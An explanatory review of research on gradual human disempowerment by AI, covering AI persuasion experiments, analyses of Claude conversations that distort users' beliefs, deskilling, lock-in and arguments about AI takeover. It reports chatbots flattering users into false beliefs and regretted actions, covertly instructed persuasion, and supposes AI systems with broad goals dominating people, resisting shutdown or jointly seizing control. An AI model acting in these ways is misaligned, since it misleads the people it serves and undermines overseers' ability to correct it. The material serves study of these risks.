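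Myerson's earlier research helps to explain why he emphasises local institutions. *Local agency costs of political centralization* examines when a ruler would dismiss a corrupt local official. Suppose an official steals 40 from the budget for a road and passes 15 of it to the ruler. If the bad road leads residents to invest less and the ruler loses 30 in taxes as a result, the ruler gains by dismissing the official. If the state's income comes mainly from data centres, the ruler might lose only 5 in taxes and would be better off keeping him. Residents are then protected only if they can remove the official themselves, for instance in a local election.

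Myerson (2024) adds in *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* that states need both agents who are loyal to the centre and local investors who trust the state to protect them. AI could provide the loyal agents and make the local investors less important. Myerson has argued elsewhere that local government also gives voters a supply of leaders who have shown they can use power responsibly.

States leave some decisions to local people for a practical reason: they know things the capital doesn't. AI may also remove that reason. Goldfarb's *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* discusses a model by Brynjolfsson and Hitzig in which AI lets headquarters obtain this knowledge and process much more of it. A ministry that could see every school's daily records would need to trust head teachers less.

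But citizens can use AI too. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes how an AI agent could check a politician's claims against the evidence and the politician's earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise. This would help people vote well, but it wouldn't restore the leverage they had as taxpayers or soldiers, so it would help most in countries where votes still decide who governs.

### What governments let AI decide

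*Local Leadership in the Era of Artificial Intelligence & the Tech Oligarchy* (2025), a Local Progress report for local elected officials, says that technology billionaires have gained enormous power over the US federal government and use AI as a main tool to shrink it. A well-documented but more modest case comes from 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, built an AI tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica reported that the tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, although it processed only the first few pages of each and badly overestimated the value of some.

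The tool only gave advice, and the department said its staff reviewed the results, so most of the influence lay with the officials who wanted cuts and the engineer who told the model what to look for. The model also had some influence, because its mistakes affected which contracts came under review.

In January 2026 Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, began a six-state trial in which private companies use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request, so the software has no formal authority. But the companies earn a share of the money that refusals save. They and the agency that wrote the payment terms probably have more influence over patients than the AI does.

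The United Arab Emirates, a federation of Gulf monarchies, announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to help write and amend its laws, and expected this to make the process up to 70% faster. The rulers still approve the laws, but they would need fewer legal drafters, who are among the people best placed to point out what a new law would do.

Albania has gone furthest in giving AI a title. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama named a system called Diella minister for public procurement and said it would gradually take over decisions about government contracts, which would give it real authority. But the president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so the appointment legally gave him more power than it gave Diella.

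In all four cases, the people who command the systems seem to have gained more influence than the systems themselves. This could change if rulers came to rely on AI for information as well as for work. A president with 20 human ministers can compare their reports and use their rivalries to find out who is lying. If copies of one model write all 20 reports, the reports may agree even when they are wrong, and the president may have no independent source to check them against.

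## How AI systems influence what people believe and choose

A president who gets 20 reports from copies of one AI model can still sign or veto every bill, but the model shapes what the president believes the bills would do. Voters, shareholders and parents can likewise keep all their formal powers but use them as an AI system suggests. Persuasion could therefore give AI systems influence even if wages stayed high and governments still needed their citizens.

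This influence could also weaken people's defences against the other steps. A democratic government is unlikely to tax AI companies or limit delegation to AI systems unless voters want it to, and AI systems might affect what voters want.

### Ideas that no longer need human carriers

Kulveit and colleagues extend their argument to culture, meaning the beliefs, values and habits that people learn from one another. Until recently, an idea could spread only if people took it up, remembered it and passed it on. This gave culture a kind of implicit alignment with human interests, because an idea that ruined everyone who held it tended to disappear with them. For example, the Shakers, a Christian group whose members gave up sex and so had no children, numbered several thousand in the 19th century and have almost died out.

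Many harmful practices pass this filter, as foot-binding did for centuries in China, but a society could not hold on to ideas that stopped most people from feeding themselves or raising children. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a partly critical blog post about the paper, describes this limit as economic, because culture had to keep people productive, and therefore alive. If AI does the work, a society could prosper even after adopting ideas that make its people helpless.

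*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how AI systems can now make, select and pass on ideas. Suppose one AI agent writes an article, a recommendation system shows it to millions of people, other agents summarise it, and next year's models train on the summaries. The article's main idea could spread widely even if no person found it true or useful. With more compute, this loop could run faster and handle more ideas.

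People still have some control over the loop, because they choose which AI systems to use. The blog post also objects that such paths to disempowerment depend on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues something other than what people want. An assistant that served its user could filter out harmful ideas. This is a good objection, but it holds only if assistants serve people's long-term interests, and users may prefer assistants that agree with them.

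The direct evidence for AI's effect on culture so far concerns fairly small changes in the words people use, which are much less serious than changes in their values. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) summarises research by Yakura and others, who found that words ChatGPT favours became more common in people's spontaneous speech after its release. In a randomised experiment, people who picked up a word from an AI kept using it after the conversation ended.

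Writing assistance may have a larger effect. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) finds that language models significantly alter the meaning of what people write, and notes that AI text has already appeared in parliamentary speeches, film scripts and messages to loved ones. If a model changes the meaning of a politician's speech and the politician reads it out without noticing, they may spread a view that nobody held.

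### Whether more compute makes AI more persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. The largest model was trained with more than 10,000 times as much compute as the smallest. In each conversation, the model argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of a control group.

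On average, a persuasive conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. The table shows how much various changes added.

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different later training | 3.50 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.63 |
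| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

Training compute for the leading models has grown about fivefold a year, so larger models alone would add about 1.1 points of persuasiveness a year. This estimate may be too high. Commercial models showed no reliable link between size and persuasiveness, probably because companies train them so differently after the main training run.

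Compute may matter more when a model is running than when it is being trained. In the method that picks among draft replies, the model wrote at least 12 drafts at each turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, chose the draft most likely to change the person's mind. This takes at least 12 times as much computing per reply, but it made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Groups that cannot afford to train a large model could therefore use this method too.

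The most persuasive models made many factual claims in their conversations. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across the experiment. Making more claims often reduced accuracy. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that the volume of claims matters. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI wrote almost 300 words per reply within a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a non-political chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while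 talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it made 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. So the AI seems to win mainly by saying more in the same time. This advantage might be smaller in spoken conversation, where people can take in only so many words a minute.

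*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay lower, in-state college fees rose by 20 percentage points among people who talked to an AI, compared with 14 points among those who watched a video of a human advocate. The video lasted a minute at most, so the AI had more time to make its case. Instructions to argue with facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13, which suggests that the advice from the 2025 experiments doesn't work for every model.

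Changing people's opinions also differs from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used AI to ask people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the AI raised the share who signed by almost 20 percentage points. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and fact-based arguments produced the fewest. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed with the petition. AI might therefore affect politics mainly by getting sympathisers to act, an effect that studies of opinion would miss.

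### How long the effects last

In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the study that tested AI against debaters and fundraisers, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

The effect of one conversation is therefore small after several months. To keep someone's opinion changed, an AI system would probably have to bring up the subject repeatedly. A chatbot that people use every day could easily do this, provided they don't notice or mind.

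### Persuasion in ordinary use

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a political topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people during everyday use. They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and let registered voters in three US states get used to it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups for another eight weeks:

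- One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation.
- A control group used the ordinary chatbot.
- The last group also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of secret persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 shift from a single open conversation. The researchers estimate that in a vote on the question, secret persuasion would have shifted the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

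The main obstacle was that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and later added features that encouraged talk about the economy. Four in ten people in the group never encountered the subject, and those who did usually got a passing remark instead of a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

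The tenfold gap partly reflects timing, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the secret remarks were days or weeks old. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as in the study with debaters, only about 0.05 standard deviations would remain after several months, not far from the secret remarks' 0.034. But timing can't explain the whole gap, because the secret effect was only about 0.1 even among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject within the last 24 hours.

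The experiment is good evidence that a company could not easily change millions of political opinions unnoticed. It is weaker evidence about people who ask for political advice, though few people seem to do so. According to Anthropic data that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and only 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation.

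### Conversations that could distort beliefs, values or actions

People ask chatbots about their relationships, health and work much more often than about elections. *Who's in Charge?* examines whether such conversations could reduce people's ability to see their situation accurately and act on their own values. The four researchers, some of whom worked at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of them also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

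To protect users' privacy, AI models read and sorted the conversations. One model first removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as most technical work. A stronger model then looked for three problems and rated each from none to severe:

| Problem | What it means | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI could give the user a false picture of reality | It confirms a delusion about a government plot |
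| Distorted values | The user hands moral judgements to the AI | The user trusts only the AI's view of right and wrong |
| Distorted actions | The user hands personal decisions to the AI | The AI makes many decisions across the user's life |

These ratings describe what a conversation could do to someone, since researchers usually can't see what users do next. The most common severe rating was for the potential to distort beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations. Severe ratings for the other two problems were rarer, but each applied to more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for at least one problem, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

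A low rate can still mean a large number of cases. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and 0.076% carry a severe risk of distorted beliefs, then

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day

or about 28 million a year. One person may have many of these conversations, so the number of people is probably much smaller. The rate may also differ for other chatbots.

Such a low rate is hard to measure accurately. In tests, more than 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of a human's rating, but that leaves room for mistakes. If the model wrongly labelled one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about 50,000 of the 76,000 would be false alarms. The count could also be too low, because the first step probably discarded about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe problems, and rating each conversation separately misses problems that build up over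 weeks.

The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. In 0.018%, users had acted on the AI's advice in ways that didn't reflect their own values. Some sent a partner or relative messages that the AI had written and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

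In most cases, users already had a suspicion or hope, the AI confirmed it enthusiastically, and they built on its answer. Users also tended to ask directly for moral verdicts and ready-made messages, and they rarely pushed back.

The researchers looked for changes over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, especially from about June 2025. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the rise, because rates also rose within those topics. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings, so the trend is weak evidence that AI itself became more harmful.

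Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. They also did so when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, perhaps because they didn't know it was false. They rated conversations lower than average when they had acted against their values. A company that trained its chatbot only on such ratings could therefore reward it for misleading people in ways they don't notice.

The researchers also tested one of the models that score replies during training. Choosing the replies it scored highest didn't change the rate of harmful replies much, so the training signal neither strongly encouraged the problem nor corrected it.

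### From individual effects to influence over society

Chatbots' effects on public opinion can cancel out when their biases differ, but not when they share the same bias. If five of ten equally popular chatbots raise their users' support for a tax by 5 points and the other five lower it by 5, the national average stays the same, although the two groups of users end up further apart. If all ten raise support by 1 point, the average rises by 1 point. Someone who compared the chatbots' answers would be unlikely to notice this bias, because all ten share it.

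AI models may share biases because developers train them on much of the same text. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) suggests that language models could preserve today's norms and biases by reproducing them around the world, including in the text that trains later models. It leaves open how this would affect cultural diversity. If models do preserve norms and biases in this way, society might change less than it otherwise would, and people who want it to change would lose influence.

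Competition between persuaders might limit AI's influence. If both sides in an election use equally good AI, neither gains much over the other. Cheap AI could also help a small charity or local campaign compete with richer opponents. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the AI could then gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

Persuasive AI can make people's beliefs more accurate too. Across nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, a larger effect than the open conversation about basic income had. People who learn they were wrong about a vaccine or an election have more control over their lives, even though an AI changed their minds.

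AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories, and people seem bad at noticing when they are being misled. In the experiments with debaters and fundraisers, people were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false. Whether AI persuasion is beneficial therefore depends heavily on the AI's developers and on whoever writes its instructions.

Teaching people how AI works may help them resist being persuaded by it. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) found that people had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by an AI after a short exercise in which they played the part of a language model in training. If half of them would have been persuaded without the exercise, about 37% would be persuaded with it. The result only just reached statistical significance, and the exercise would do some harm if it also made people reject AI's accurate claims.

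### Influence that someone directs and influence nobody chose

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok started inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The incident shows that a chatbot's answers can change quickly for all its users at once, and that a crude attempt at persuasion would be obvious. If a company changed its chatbot's answers deliberately to persuade people, the company would gain influence, not the chatbot. The same is true of a political campaign that uses AI to exchange messages with voters.

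Outsiders have a reasonable chance of detecting this kind of influence. A chatbot can only persuade people through what it says, so auditors can ask it the same questions every week and look for a sudden change in its answers. They could miss influence aimed at a small group, or a bias that was there from the start.

Unintended influence is harder to find than deliberate influence, because there may be no secret instruction or sudden change to detect. A developer may not have intended its assistant to alter the meaning of a speech or tell a worried user that the neighbours really are spying. Training a model to produce answers that people like can lead to this behaviour.

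Flattery alone may not change many opinions. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, found that the AI flattered or accommodated almost everyone, which affected how people experienced the conversation but not whether they changed their minds. This is compatible with the findings that Claude mostly strengthened beliefs users already had. The danger may be greatest for someone who is close to a bad decision and would have dropped the idea if a friend had disagreed.

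Developers can train their models to disagree with users more, and they have some reason to, since users who regret following an AI's advice rate it poorly. But users who never discover that the advice was wrong may prefer the chatbot that agreed with them. If they can easily switch to a more agreeable chatbot, a company could lose customers by correcting them, even when the correction would leave them better able to run their own lives.

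## Why lost influence may be hard to recover, and what pushes back

Whether people can take back influence they have handed over depends a lot on how hard it would be for them to do without AI. Anyone who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it today, but a hospital that relies on AI to read its scans may need years to stop, even if it is free to do so.

### How a hospital could lose its off switch

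Suppose a hospital starts using AI to read scans, order tests and plan operations. Its contract continues to let the board switch the system off at any time, but the losses from doing so grow. The table gives invented figures for these losses, which include the harm to patients from delays.

| Year | What has changed | Cost of a month without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet, as everyone who used to do the work is still there | $0.2 million |
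| 4 | Half of these people have left, and the hospital hasn't replaced them | $2 million |
| 7 | The others rarely work without AI and have become slower at it | $6 million |
| 10 | The hospital treats twice as many patients, and its records and equipment assume that AI is running | $20 million |

Now suppose the board discovers that the AI is recommending unnecessary operations, causing $3 million of harm a month, and that fixing it will take a month. In years 1 and 4, the board would switch the AI off during the repair. In years 7 and 10, it would leave the AI on, because switching it off would do more harm than the fault does.

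Nobody has deceived the board or resisted its orders. Each change made sense at the time, and treating twice as many patients is a real benefit, which is partly why it is so hard to stop.

The supplier's bargaining position improves too. By year 10, the hospital would rather pay almost $20 million a month extra than go without AI. If a rival's system could take over within days, the hospital could still threaten to switch. A hospital can therefore depend on AI without depending on any particular AI system, provided it can move its records and the rival's system doesn't have the same fault.

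Economists use the term "lock-in" for a choice that has become hard to reverse. *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that lock-in often comes less from better technology than from sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate with others. One of its examples is the width of railway tracks, for which the United States had more than 20 incompatible standards before the Civil War. But even this kind of lock-in is sometimes reversible. Over two days in 1886, railways across the South moved one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track to match the rest of the country. They had prepared for months and still employed people who knew how to lay track.

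### What studies of skill loss have found

The best-known evidence that people lose skills when they use AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked suspicious growths on the screen but was active only on some days.

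The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, that rate fell to 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without AI. With AI it was 25.3%, though the difference between that and the original rate could be due to chance.

The study was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without experience of AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, and the centres did 74% more examinations because Poland had suspended its screening programme. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas per examination also stayed the same, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes as hard to reconcile with a real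 loss of skill.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth) of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
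|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain after AI was removed disappears once the analysis accounts for which of them did the examinations. For the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with any result between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so the trial can't rule out a loss almost as large as the one in Poland. The trial also wasn't randomised, as every doctor went through the three phases in the same order.

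Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If so, people may become less attentive while they expect AI to help them, then recover. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

Randomised experiments have found effects on learning after much shorter use. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises work by Liu and others, in which people who had briefly used AI for mathematics and reading gave up sooner and did worse without it. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar code library. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* reports that those who asked the AI for explanations scored well, while those who left all the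 work to it scored badly. The sample was small, and the test came straight after the task.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked an AI for help more often when help cost them less. Those who asked for help did worse once the AI was gone. Weaker players may have needed more help, but how much people still reasoned for themselves seemed to matter more than how often they asked. If the same is true at work, falling AI prices could weaken people's skills, though the effect would also depend on how they use AI.

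### From single tasks to whole institutions

These studies measure people who still have their jobs, doing one task, usually over minutes to months. So they cover only the third row of the hospital table, where staff get slower. They don't show what happens when the staff leave or the hospital reorganises around AI.

They also provide little evidence about people who never learn a skill, a problem that *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls "never-skilling". If experienced doctors get worse, the hospital can have them work without AI again, and *AI as Teammate* (2026) describes this as the easiest kind of skill loss to repair. But if a hospital trains no new radiologists for 15 years, it may have nobody left to teach the next ones.

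Institutions may also cope better than these studies suggest, because they can hire people whose skills are intact. The Next Web reports that Ford has been rehiring engineers to fix its AI systems' mistakes. But if every carmaker had automated the same work 20 years earlier, Ford might have found no such engineers to hire.

Hospitals or banks could test for dependence better by switching off their AI for one day every year and recording how much work they get done. A steady fall over ten years would be much stronger evidence of dependence than a fall in one doctor's detection rate.

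### How economy, culture and state can weaken one another

Governments might step in if companies became too dependent on AI, and voters might step in if governments became too dependent on it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these checks would be enough, because each institution can also harm the others. AI companies, for example, could use their profits to influence governments and public attitudes to AI, as tobacco companies did for decades with smoking.

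Attempts to repair one institution can also move the problem to another, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. They give three examples:

- A government replaces lost wages with payments. People can buy things again, but they now depend on a government that may no longer need them.
- A government regulates AI content to protect culture. It then has more control over what its citizens read and believe.
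- A country lets citizens decide more questions directly. This makes the government more responsive, but also more exposed to whatever AI persuasion does to public opinion.

Moving a burden from one institution to another can still be worthwhile if the second is stronger. A country with independent courts and a free press could probably pay a basic income without losing its democracy. The risk is greatest where one institution has to make up for the failure of all the others.

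### A simple feedback rule

A small model shows why the early losses matter so much. Let L be the amount of influence that people have lost, from 0 to 100 points. In each period,

next L = L + 2 + 0.08 × L − k × L

In each period, people lose 2 points of influence to competition. Losing influence also makes them less able to resist, so they lose another 0.08 points for each point already lost. The last term is a counter-force, such as strikes, new laws or refusal to use AI, and k is the number of points people win back for each point they have lost. All these numbers are invented. The table shows how much influence people have left.

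| Counter-force k | After 10 periods | After 20 periods | After 40 periods | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 77 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 83 | 72 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.18 | 87 | 82 | 80 | 80 |

Without a counter-force, people lose half their influence in 15 periods and the rest in only six more. A weak counter-force delays the full loss from period 21 to period 31. If the strength of the counter-force, k, is above 0.10, influence settles at a stable level instead.

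*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion with a more complicated simulation. In it, governments devote their money and best analysts to visible crises, hand more decisions to AI, and gradually lose the expertise to challenge it. Common safeguards, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions, delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but don't prevent it. Like the figures above, these depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they show only that safeguards could be too weak.

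The rule above is optimistic in assuming that people win back more influence the more they have lost, even when they have almost none left. Suppose instead that the counter-force also shrinks in proportion to the influence people still have. Influence now falls to zero if k is 0.18, and settles at about 85 if k is 0.25. Even then, a war or financial crisis that pushed it below about 47 would start a fall that people could no longer stop.

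### Conflict, refusal and uneven adoption

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, in effect argues that the gradual scenarios leave out k. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, he examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He argues that both include only feedback that makes matters worse, and that they treat people as onlookers who hardly react as they lose control of their society.

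History gives reasons to doubt that people would be so passive. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička accepts that these revolts often had little lasting effect. But many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise. In 2023, Hollywood screenwriters went on strike partly over AI and won a contract that bars studios from making them use it.

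Individuals may also refuse AI. An AI system that watches or directs people could provoke what psychologists call "reactance", the urge to win back a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. Others may defend AI because they have grown attached to AI companions or depend on AI companies for their jobs. Jedlička expects the two groups to clash, possibly violently. Public blame of AI for a round of layoffs would then matter more than whether AI really caused them.

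Adoption will probably be uneven too. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger worker protections than the United States, and China's Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI. Jedlička therefore finds a single worldwide loss of influence unlikely. Slow adopters could also help others recover, because they would still have people who could do the work without AI.

He thinks that if enough people expect AI to take over, they may restrict it while it is still fairly weak, and so prevent the takeover they expected. He calls such a turning point a "social singularity".

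This is a serious gap in the gradual scenarios, although Kulveit and colleagues do think people can still intervene, and they list ways to do so. The critique's main weakness is that it doesn't estimate how strong the reaction would be. Jedlička also concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power, and that society might follow the gradual path for a long time before any unrest. Conflict could also speed up the loss of human influence if a frightened government responded to protests by automating its police.

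### Whether resistance can survive competition

Even strong resistance may fail if it puts those who resist at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence. For example, if one country limits AI and grows by 2% a year while an equally large rival grows by 5%, the rival's economy will be twice as large after 24 years. The first country may then loosen its limits because it fears for its security.

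In the feedback rule, this means competition takes more than 2 points per period. If it takes 4, a counter-force of 0.12 no longer keeps influence at 50, and people eventually lose all of it. A counter-force of 0.18 still prevents that, but influence settles at 60 instead of 80.

Resistance works better when it covers all the main competitors. The screenwriters' contract applies to every major studio, so following it doesn't put one studio at a disadvantage to another. Local services such as schools face little foreign competition, which makes it easier for a country to keep people in charge of them.

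Governments have no equivalent of the screenwriters' union. But most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so limits there would remove much of the pressure on everyone else. An agreement between the United States and China would remove more of it, though each would need a way to check that the other was complying.

### Keeping delegation reversible

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that preparations for recovery begin before a failure. For the hospital, this could mean keeping enough trained staff to run a reduced service and regularly testing that they can. Suppose this costs $0.5 million a month and cuts the cost of a month without AI in year 10 from $20 million to $2.5 million. The board could then switch off the faulty AI, because the $3 million of harm it causes would exceed the $2.5 million cost of stopping it.

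The fallback costs $6 million a year and saves $17.5 million for each month without AI, so it is worth the money only if the hospital expects to need it for more than about ten days a year. Many managers would probably risk going without one, especially if competing hospitals did. A rule that all hospitals must have a fallback would remove the competitive disadvantage of paying for one, as long as inspectors tested the fallbacks and didn't just read the plans.

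Occasional days without AI may not be enough to maintain skills. The Polish doctors worked without AI on many days and still seemed to get worse, if the study is right. How people use AI on the other days may matter more. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people hand over less of their thinking to an AI assistant when feedback makes them reflect on how they use it. Earlier experiments had shown that assistants which guide users instead of answering for them can prevent a loss of performance, but had not shown that people end up performing better than they would without AI.

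For governments, Sahoo proposes budgets for long-term problems that politicians can't raid in a crisis, and a requirement that people deliberate on the most important decisions themselves. This requirement is meant to keep people in practice, even if AI would decide faster or better. Kulveit and colleagues suggest subsidising human participation in key sectors and requiring AI systems to produce laws and other outputs that people can understand. But they regard limits on AI mostly as a way to gain time, because firms may get around them.

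### Measuring how much influence people have left

A society can respond to a loss of influence only if it notices it. Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators:

- **Economy:** AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; the share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes; and how much money AI systems spend without supervision.
- **Culture:** the share of widely read or watched material that people mainly create, and how many people have close relationships with AI.
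- **State:** how complex laws are, how much courts, ministries and security forces use AI, and whether democratic procedures still change what governments do.

They also want researchers to track how influence passes between these areas, for instance through lobbying. A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, has started to collect such indicators.

Most of these indicators measure how much people use AI, not how much influence they have lost. People may easily regain control of a company where AI makes 90% of the decisions if its staff could do the work tomorrow, while a company where AI makes 30% may be unable to function without it. Measuring how long an institution can run without AI, how many people could do the work, and how often a human objection has changed a decision would be more informative.

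The indicators would also have to be quite precise. Under the feedback rule, people have 77 points of influence left after ten periods if the counter-force is 0.05, and 83 if it is 0.12. Someone using a rough measure might not be able to tell these cases apart, yet people eventually lose everything in the first and keep half in the second.

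## Whether a gain for AI must be a loss for humans

If influence is a fixed quantity, like land, whatever AI systems gain must come from people. Writers on AI takeover often argue at length that AI systems could become very powerful, then take the human loss for granted. In a paper in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, Bales assumes that AI systems will gain a great deal of power and asks whether people would have to lose theirs.

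### An argument that uses "power" in two senses

The simplest argument for a human loss has three steps:

1. AI systems will gain a great deal of power.
2. Whenever one party gains power, another party loses it.
3. So others, probably including humans, will lose power.

The first two steps are about different kinds of power. The usual argument for step 1 is that money and technology help with almost any goal, so AI systems with goals will tend to acquire them. This is power-to, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. In Bales's example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and the patients can also do more with their lives.

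Step 2 is true of illegitimate power-over. If a gang can force shopkeepers to pay it, the shopkeepers have lost something simply because the gang has this power. But the example of the basketball coach shows that step 2 isn't true of power-over in general. The argument fails because "power" changes meaning between the steps.

The conclusion could still be true. Someone could repair the argument by showing that AI systems will also gain illegitimate power over people, or that people will end up with less power-to because of how AI systems gain and use theirs. Either repair depends on facts about future AI systems and the world around them.

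### Three things people could lose

Besides disenfranchisement, humanity's loss of a say over the direction of civilisation, Bales describes two other kinds of human disempowerment:

- **Domination:** AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- **Incapacitation:** people can no longer build good daily lives, for example because they can't get food and shelter or form friendships. This is close to absolute disempowerment.

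AI systems might seek power over people to obtain their labour, or to stop them from switching the systems off or building a rival. Bales thinks AI systems would clearly be able to dominate people if they ran the armed forces and the economy and could ignore human interests. He therefore concentrates on whether they would use this ability.

Incapacitation and disenfranchisement depend more on the systems' goals. One stock-trading system might have to advise, within the next minute, whether to buy a particular share, which it can do without affecting anyone's life. Another might have the goal of making as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. More labour, electricity and protection from interference would always help it, so it has a reason to take things people need and to suppress even minor interference. It also has a reason to influence which laws governments pass 50 years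 from now.

Bales calls the second kind of goal broadly scoped, and leaves open whether AI systems will develop such goals. An open-ended instruction isn't enough to produce one. Luna was told to set up a shop that made money, with no upper limit on how much, yet it lost track of its own attendance policy. Still, narrow goals don't completely rule out a takeover. If seizing control were easy enough, many systems with small goals might agree to do it together and then serve all of those goals.

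### Strong enough to control people, weak enough to need them

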